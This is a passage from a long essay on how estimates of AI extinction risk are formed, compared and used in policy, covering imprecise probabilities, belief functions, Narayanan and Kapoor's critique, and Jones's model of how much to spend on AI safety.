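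Past accuracy doesn't show whose estimates to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025. For the long-range questions, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. However, this group included only five AI experts, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters may have scored well because they know one another's opinions.

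### Ten percent from the machines

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers had varied five times as much.

This agreement is poor evidence that the risk is near 10%. Developers train their models on much the same text, which includes reports of expert surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers probably reflect human opinion, shaped by the developers' alignment training. Adding them to the human answers would count some of the same opinions twice and make the range look narrower than the evidence allows.

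More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as an echo. Better models may have learned more from their evidence, or their developers may have trained them differently. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates but raised the upper limits the models gave.

### Belief as a set of probabilities

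A decision-maker with no good reason to trust one side over the other could treat every probability from 0.1% to 25% as consistent with the evidence. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a person can suspend judgement between probabilities, just as they can between scientific theories.

In a 1991 book, the statistician Peter Walley connected the ends of the range to the prices at which a person would buy or sell a bet. Suppose a bet pays $1,000 if some event happens. Someone whose probability for the event runs from 0.1% to 25% would buy the bet for $1 or less, sell it for $250 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Someone with a single probability of 4% would buy below $40 and sell above it.

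James Joyce, another philosopher, argued that using ranges respects the evidence. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 4% holds that it is definitely less likely than drawing the one red ball from an urn of 20, and nobody has grounds for such a fine comparison. In Joyce's account, a person's opinion is like that of a committee. Each member has one probability and revises it in the normal way when evidence comes in, and the person holds only the views that all the members share.

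Choosing the ends of the range is still a judgement. The survey medians are a convenient choice, but individual answers ran from 0% to 100%. If the committee included all of them, its range would never narrow, because members who start at exactly 0% or 100% would stay there whatever evidence they saw.

### One choice under several rules

Suppose that a safety programme costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the programme, the expected gain is

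0.1 × p × 1,000 − 1 = 100p − 1

so the programme pays for itself if p is above 1%.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss without the programme | Expected loss with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% | 250 | 226 | +24 |

Someone willing to put weights on the two camps needs only a rough idea of the weights. If p is either 0.1% or 25%, the average exceeds 1% when the higher figure has a weight above about 3.6%. To turn the programme down, a person would have to be over 96% sure that the sceptics are right.

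Maximin expected value leads to the same choice without any weights. The least favourable probability for both options is 25%, at which the programme reduces the expected loss from 250 to 226. The rule would adopt the programme for any range whose upper end is above 1%, however low the other end is. This result depends on applying the rule to total losses. A finance ministry that treats the status quo as zero and considers only the programme's net effect would find a worst case of −0.9 and reject the programme.

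Levi and Walley proposed more permissive rules. Under Levi's rule, E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it is the best under at least one probability in the range. The programme is best at 25% and doing nothing is best at 0.1%, so both are acceptable. Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it under every probability in the range. Neither option beats the other across the whole range, so both are acceptable under this rule too.

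The two permissive rules can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose a smaller programme costs 0.6 and removes 4% of the risk, for a gain of 40p − 0.6. E-admissibility rules it out because it is never the best of the three options. Doing nothing is better when the probability is below 1%, and the full programme is better above that. Maximality allows it because it beats doing nothing at 25% and beats the full programme at 0.1%.

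Whether the programme is compulsory therefore depends on which rule is applied to the range. If the whole range lay above 1%, every rule would make it compulsory. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study took a similar view of much larger stakes, writing that the same policies are needed whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are "too damn high".

### Elga's objection, with programmes instead of bets

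Adam Elga describes two bets on a coin that together guarantee a profit, although a person may refuse either one. Public spending has a close parallel. Suppose a government can start the new programme at a cost of 1, and can also close an old programme that costs 1.5 and removes exactly as much risk. Closing the old one gains 1.5 − 100p, which is positive if p is 0.1% and strongly negative if p is 25%. The permissive rules therefore allow the government to keep the old programme, and they also allow it to refuse the new one. If it does both, it pays 1.5 for protection it could have had for 1.

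One reply is that the government should consider the two decisions together. Swapping the programmes saves 0.5 whatever p is, so even the permissive rules then forbid keeping the old one and refusing the new one. Elga answered with a case in which the government refused the new programme last year and the offer has lapsed. If the government must stay consistent with that refusal, it now has to close the old programme. A second government with the same beliefs and the same old programme, but which never had the offer, may keep it, even though closing the programme would have the same effects in both countries.

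Defenders of imprecise probability can accept this. People who can't rank two careers often stick with the one they chose because switching back and forth would be wasteful, and nobody thinks them irrational for letting an earlier choice affect a later one. Defenders can add that a government with a single probability avoids the waste only by acting on a number it has no evidence for. A government that applies maximin to total losses also avoids the waste in this example, because it pays for both programmes.

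### When information widens the range

Another objection concerns learning. Suppose somebody's probability that present methods can keep very powerful AI under control runs from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether the methods work tosses a fair coin out of sight. The friend says "match" if the coin landed heads and the methods work, or if it landed tails and they don't. Otherwise the friend says "no match".

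Before the friend speaks, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. If the friend says "match", heads becomes as probable as the claim that the methods work. If the friend says "no match", heads becomes as probable as the claim that they fail. Both claims have a probability of anywhere from 10% to 90%, so the person knows in advance that either answer will replace a precise belief with a very vague one, an effect philosophers call dilation.

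It can make free information look harmful. Before the friend speaks, a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 1. Afterwards, its worst expected value is −0.6, so a person who goes by the worst case and has nothing else at stake would refuse the bet and would prefer not to have heard what the friend said.

Joyce and other defenders reply that dilation is the right response to this unusual evidence. Once the friend has spoken, a bet on heads becomes a bet on whether the methods work, which the person knows very little about. Each member of the imaginary committee has reasoned correctly, and they now disagree about the coin because they already disagreed about AI. This helps explain the vagueness, but people who follow a cautious rule may still pay to avoid learning something.

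### When the range is too wide to guide anyone

The permissive rules require the programme only when every probability in the range is above 1%, and require refusing it only when every probability is below 1%. Raising the sceptics' 0.1% above 1% would take evidence about 10 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Lowering the concerned group's 25% below 1% would take evidence about 33 times as likely if a catastrophe isn't coming as if it is. Evidence that strong may not arrive soon. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a highly informative question where a "yes" would raise a sceptic's estimate from 1% to 3.4%, a factor of about 3.5 by the same measure.

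The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that an act's indirect effects over the centuries may be far larger than its direct ones, and that we often can't tell whether they are good or bad. If our probabilities for these effects are imprecise enough, maximality allows us to give to a charity that does little measurable good instead of one that saves many lives. Mogensen concluded that we lack a convincing decision theory that takes our uncertainty seriously and still supports the usual priorities of people who try to do the most good, not that the choice is unimportant.

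A safety programme can have the same difficulty. It might make AI systems look safe and so encourage companies to release them sooner. If its effect could be anywhere between removing a tenth of the risk and adding a fiftieth to it, the gain would range from −6 to +24 even if everybody agreed that p was 25%, and the permissive rules would allow either choice. Maximin favoured the programme when only p was uncertain, but would now reject it, because its worst expected loss is 256, against 250 without it.

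A supporter of the permissive rules can say that having two acceptable options is different from being unable to act. The government may adopt the programme for another reason, such as being able to cancel it later. A supporter of single probabilities will find this evasive. If the programme does remove a tenth of the risk, a government that refuses it acts as though p were below 1%, and citizens can reasonably ask whether its officials believe that.

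### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn proposes a different way to represent ignorance, developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It divides each expert's confidence into three shares that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. *Belief* in catastrophe is the first share, and *plausibility* is the first share plus ignorance. For Lohn's die, which has one star, two blanks and three hidden sides, belief in a star is 1/6 and plausibility is 4/6.

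Belief that a claim is true and belief that it is false need not add up to 100%. For example, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone, the jury has 80% belief in that person's guilt. The other 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Belief in innocence is therefore zero, so the plausibility of guilt is 100%.

Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study could have the same belief in catastrophe. The sceptics' 0.1% might come from shares of belief of 0.0005 for, 0.4995 against and 0.5 ignorance. The concerned group's 25% might come from 0.0005 for, 0.0015 against and 0.998 ignorance. They would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn thinks this is unlikely because each group gave positive arguments for its view, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle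 it.

These figures exclude ignorance by dividing the share for by the combined shares for and against. Another common convention splits ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which would give the sceptics a probability of 25% and the concerned group 50% from the same shares. The three shares therefore don't determine a probability until someone decides how to count ignorance.

### Two experts at 15% and 20%

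The method also needs a rule for combining experts. In Lohn's example, one is 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%. If neither admits any ignorance, they are 85% and 80% certain that it won't happen. Multiplying the shares gives

- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- in conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Ronald Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance instead, so belief is 3% and plausibility is 32%.

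| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

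Dempster's rule treats expert estimates of 15% and 20% as independent evidence and combines them into 4.2%, which is lower than either. When no weight is assigned to ignorance, the rule matches Bayes's theorem with a starting probability of 50%. An estimate of 15% is then evidence against a catastrophe, and two such estimates are stronger evidence than one. But if both experts had started at 1% and independently found reasons to go up to 15% and 20%, Bayes's theorem would give 81%. If they had only read the same articles, neither estimate would add evidence to the other. In that case Lohn recommends pooling them in a way that resembles averaging, which gives about 17% here.

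Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and varied results, and warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when experts disagree. The shares are also as hard to estimate as p(doom), but Lohn's main claim is that they describe the state of the evidence better.

A better description of the evidence still doesn't determine what to do. A programme worth adopting when the probability of extinction exceeds 1% looks worthwhile on every line of the table. One that costs ten times as much is worthwhile only above 10%, and the same two experts' estimates then support refusing it if combined as 4.2%, adopting it if combined as 32% to 100%, and either choice if combined as 3% to 32%. Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but an opponent could quote the low belief figure from the same assessment.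 High plausibility also requires no evidence, because in complete ignorance a catastrophe and its absence are both 100% plausible, as is the possibility that a precaution makes things worse. A government choosing between these figures needs to know the consequences of wrongly adopting or wrongly refusing a programme, and has to decide which mistake it would rather risk.

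## The argument that AI extinction estimates are too unreliable for policy

Some critics think that governments should not use any of these figures. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind if researchers or companies do so. They object to governments using such numbers to justify costly restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models openly. Their argument has six steps:

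1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject, above all when the costs are high and fall on some people more than others.
2. If the reason is a probability, somebody must be able to justify it from similar past events, from a tested theory or from the forecaster's record.
3. No past event is similar enough to extinction through AI.
4. No tested theory predicts it.
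5. The existing estimates are therefore personal judgements, and nobody has a record of success at making judgements of this kind.
6. So governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of these estimates.

### Past cases, theories and guesses

A car insurer predicts a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Comparing the driver with a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate extinction risk from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these comparisons can show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

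Even thousands of past cases may not help much in estimating extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extended the trend in deaths from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction over 50 years. But the chance could be a thousand times lower if the trend bends down only slightly beyond the largest attacks on record.

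Asteroids are the exception because researchers have both a theory and data for estimating the risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. Nobody has a similar theory or data for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain, but that estimate would not help anyone judge whether people could control the result.

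That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates within a single tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more, and that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation. Changing how the question is asked can shift estimates even more. titotal cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. When the institute followed up by giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asking for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million. At least one of those medians must be wrong by a factor of more than 700, though people who have studied the subject may be harder to sway than the public.

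A defender of the estimates can reply that arguments like Carlsmith's six steps are more than guesses, because a sceptic can examine the reasons for each step. The steps do give such reasons, but the probability assigned to each one is still a judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who distinguish a probability from the confidence behind it. A government may have good reason to treat two advisers' advice differently even if both say 5%. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI estimates do badly on the first two. They may do badly on the third too, since the answer to one of the most useful questions in the 2023 study would hardly have brought the sceptics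 and the concerned experts closer together.

None of this changes Howard's result that only the mean matters in a single choice made without further information. Confidence matters for other questions, such as whether to investigate first and whether officials can defend the number to the people their policy would burden.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A good enough track record could show which forecasters to trust, even without a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the usual scoring methods can barely detect a forecaster who overestimates rare dangers.

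They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G also reports it unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%, even if the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and F and G forecast different events. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of scoring higher.

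The answer depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave a probability of zero to an event that then occurs.

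Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling F and G apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up one event in a hundred, and they differ on those by less than a percentage point. F's average advantage is therefore tiny compared with the variation in scores that comes from which events happen to occur.

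| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per forecast | 0.000025 | 0.0000003 |
| Typical effect of luck on one score | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Forecasts needed, by Narayanan and Kapoor's rough calculation | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Forecasts needed, by a fuller calculation | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Forecasts needed if F and G answer the same questions | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |

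The effect of luck on an average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, the effect of luck on a single forecast is about 20,000 times as large as F's advantage, so it takes 20,000² (400 million) forecasts to make the two equal, and about five times as many to be 95% sure. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are lower because they left out the constants. They found that if G's lowest forecast is ε, the number needed grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

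These numbers are so large mostly because F and G are assumed to forecast different events. In a tournament, they would answer the same questions and get identical scores on 99% of them. Luck on those questions would cancel out, so about 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1%, and the others wouldn't help distinguish F from G. A tester who asked only about rare events could therefore expose G with about 1,000 questions.

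Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether we should trust someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% or someone who puts it at one in a million. If there were 300 independent dangers of the same kind, each with a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happened would be only 5%. Seeing none happen would therefore be strong evidence against the 1% forecast. But there aren't 300 dangers like extinction through AI, so the scoring argument depends on the earlier claim that nothing similar has happened before, and it adds less than it seems to.

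Narayanan and Kapoor also use the scoring rules to argue that forecasts are probably too high. A forecaster who thinks the risk could fall anywhere in a wide range has a reason to report a number near the top, because the penalty for going too low is so severe. More exactly, they say in a note, the rules reward reporting the mean of the range, while the forecaster's real belief might be closer to the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk lies between one in a million and 1%, with every tenfold step equally likely. The median is 0.01% and the mean is about 0.11%, eleven times higher. But by Howard's result the mean is the right number for a decision, so a government has no reason to lower a forecast just because it is the mean rather than the median.

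Narayanan and Kapoor's other reasons for suspecting exaggeration are stronger. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might estimate too low, but find them less persuasive and leave them out.

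### From unreliable estimates to a policy

Even if the estimates are as bad as Narayanan and Kapoor think, it doesn't follow that governments should leave AI development unrestricted. They advise governments to reject restrictions, which they think would probably increase the risk, and to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked whether a policy that has to help when the risk is negligible shouldn't also have to help when the risk is high.

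A policy is helpful at a negligible risk only if it is worth its cost when the probability is close to zero. The safety programme from the previous section is worth its cost only when the risk is above 1%, so it would fail this test even if most experts put the risk at 5%. A government that applied the test would therefore be acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if it refused to use any estimate.

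Another reader raised a problem that supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. Two experts may both say 5%, one because they expect strict regulation and would say 50% without it, and the other because they would say 5% with or without it. Strict regulation would be very valuable if the first expert is right and useless if the second is. Climate economists can at least compare a policy with business as usual, but AI has no clear equivalent, because companies already make their systems more controllable as a normal part of selling them.

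Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that restrictions are a mistake also seems to come from their own expectations about AI. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they agreed with that forecast, they would support making the safe arrival of AGI a global priority. They disagree with it because the question defined intelligence by performance in exams.

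Narayanan and Kapoor set out those expectations in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they again rejected scenarios in which AI progress suddenly accelerates. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI continues the pattern of past technologies. If electricity is a fair guide to AI, then AI has a reference class after all. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they offer a causal account of how technologies spread and don't derive a probability from it. Even so, a government that follows their advice relies on a prediction that reasonable people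 reject.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence is that people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions have to justify those estimates, but people who oppose the restrictions don't have to prove that the risk is low.

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had changed the emphasis of this argument but kept its conclusion. In their newsletter, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they ask for a stronger justification the more a policy acts on harms that have not yet appeared, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal democratic process. Voluntary testing of models before release needs little justification by this standard, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. They oppose attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, partly because they doubt that these would work. Rivals can match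 the best AI models within months, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They would rather invest in society's resilience to attacks. Much of this case concerns the drawbacks and effectiveness of restrictions, so it would still matter if the estimates became reliable.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a risk. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas, between emergency rooms and courts, which both set the burden of proof to prevent the worse mistake. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

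A simple formula shows what divides Price from Narayanan and Kapoor. Let C be the cost of restricting AI when it would have been safe, and L the cost of permitting it when it leads to disaster. If the restriction would prevent the disaster, it has the lower expected cost when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then by the same formula a court should convict only when it is more than 91% sure of guilt. If permitting a disastrous AI system is 999 times as bad as banning a safe one, a government should act when the risk is above 0.1%. The risk must be higher to justify a restriction that removes only part of it.

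Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the formula and argue that C is larger than Price supposes, or that restrictions remove little of the risk. Their appeal to legitimacy is a different kind of objection. They hold that the state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief, and a large L doesn't make the belief less controversial. But permitting a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people. If an AI system could kill everyone, those who never agreed to that risk can also ask for a justification, and the belief that the risk is negligible is just as controversial. The principle works best for restrictions whose benefits are speculative and whose burden falls on a few identifiable people. It gives less guidance when restricting the technology and permitting it would both burden people against their will.

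Price also argues that rough probabilities can be useful. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, although they had no large trials to support the warning. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. Price says that when a choice can't be avoided, and doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with evidence like this. The example is a little too convenient, because people remember warnings that came true better than the many that didn't. It still shows that officials sometimes have to act on numbers that would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's tests.

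Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for preventing extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. The comparison fits people who treat extinction as infinitely bad, but it doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a 1% risk to billions of lives, which they agree would justify drastic measures if the estimate were sound. Price responds similarly to the comparison with Pascal's mugging, arguing that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Irving (2026), for instance, puts the risk at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. But this reply works only if such estimates are evidence of the actual risk. Someone who thinks Irving has no special knowledge of the matter won't be persuaded by his estimate, just as they wouldn't be persuaded by an 80% forecast of an alien landing.

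### Caution without an estimate

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) tries to argue for action on AI risk without a precise estimate. He claims that people will build superintelligent AI sooner or later, that nobody can reasonably put the chance of this happening within five years below 1%, and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He concludes that the risk calls for urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which ones.

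The 1% here is the chance that the technology arrives. If it then had a 10% chance of causing extinction, the overall risk of extinction would be 0.1%. So Chappell's premises don't support every policy that a 1% risk would. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept his conclusion, since research and resilience measures don't restrict anyone.

Some of Chappell's readers rejected the 1% figure. One argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is good evidence for it, and that present methods lack abilities it would need. titotal describes how someone could arrive at a figure like Chappell's by mistaking uncertainty about how likely something is for evidence that it is likely. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked whether Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be overconfident to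 be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Chappell answers that he is relying on evidence, not on ignorance alone. Superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has made surprising progress and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could come soon than in a decade picked at random. The geological record shows that Yellowstone rarely erupts, while the recent evidence on AI shows fast progress and has become stronger since he wrote.

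### Forecasting records on AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor do think people can usefully forecast AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, and that success in predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. They also say that if governments trust any extinction estimates, they should trust those of superforecasters rather than AI experts, because past research found that trained forecasters do better than specialists.

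Recent results count against that advice. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

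AI researchers also made large forecasting mistakes. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were also fairly close, though the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output yet. This fits Narayanan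 and Kapoor's view that new abilities take a long time to change the economy, although slow adoption by businesses would not delay the effects of an AI system that escaped control.

A forecaster who expected slow progress should now raise their estimate of extinction, but perhaps not by much. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster gave a 20% chance that AI able to overpower humanity would exist by 2100, and a 2% chance that such AI would cause extinction if it existed. The overall risk would be 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median in the tournament. Even if the forecaster became certain that such AI was coming, the estimate would rise only to 2%. Raising it further would require a change of mind about what happens after the AI arrives, and the record on test scores provides little evidence about that. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 study already agreed that AI would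 very probably surpass people at most work by 2100.

What happens afterwards depends partly on governments, companies and public opinion, which forecasters have found harder to predict. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 set of predictions by Daniel Kokotajlo. Most of the technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would reason in writing and that AI agents would follow, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

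AI systems may eventually provide a better test of how far forecasting skill extends. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026), they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and they can answer far more questions than a human team could. Researchers do not yet know how quickly the systems' accuracy declines on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. A government would need to answer that kind of question to know how much a restriction on AI would reduce the risk of extinction.

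## How much to spend on reducing extinction risk from AI

Governments can fund safety research as well as restrict AI, but they have to decide how much to spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out an amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

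### Effectiveness, risk and the value of life

Jones's simplest calculation multiplies three numbers:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones values a life at about $10 million, the figure US agencies use to judge safety rules. Consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, so an average American's remaining life is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones counts only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to future generations.

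Jones chose 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the chance that AI causes extinction within about two decades. This is below the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1% (an elasticity). At 0.01, spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. Jones says the true effect is plausibly at least this large, but cites no measurement.

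### The full model

In the full model, spending has diminishing returns. It can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75%. The danger comes after ten years, and the model solves for the share of GDP to spend in each of those years.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
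| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

More effective spending can mean a smaller budget, as in the sixth row, because less money then does most of the work.

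The best budget is zero if even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the amount people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending is worthwhile if the product is above 1. At the baseline, it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product falls to 0.3 and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero if spending is five times less effective than at the baseline.

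### Ten years of spending and one year of sacrifice

The recommended 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. At the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per American, reduces the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Yet the recommendation comes to nearly 1.6 years' GDP over the decade.

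This happens because the equation includes the benefit of ten years of spending on safety but only one year of lost consumption. Counting the loss in all ten years has almost the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The next table shows the solutions to Jones's equation with one year of loss and with ten.

| Risk without spending | Best yearly share, as published | Best yearly share, counting ten years of lost consumption |
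|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

In the corrected version, the first dollar spent at the baseline returns about 42 cents, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The case for a large budget therefore holds at the surveyed researchers' median of 5%, but not at Jones's benchmark of 1%. The 1.8% from the simple formula is likewise a share of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year if the spending is spread over a decade. Jones does spread the cost in another rough calculation, in which paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk comes to about 5% of GDP a year for two decades.

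The published chapter's abstract keeps the original conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", and reports his view that it is far above present spending. Jones has used a smaller figure in talks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that spending a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify.

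### Averaging the best answers

To account for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the effectiveness of spending from 0% to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% in 65% of them. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

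Each run finds the best budget for a government that already knows all the numbers. A real government has to choose one budget before it knows them, and the average of the budgets from the runs is generally not the best choice.

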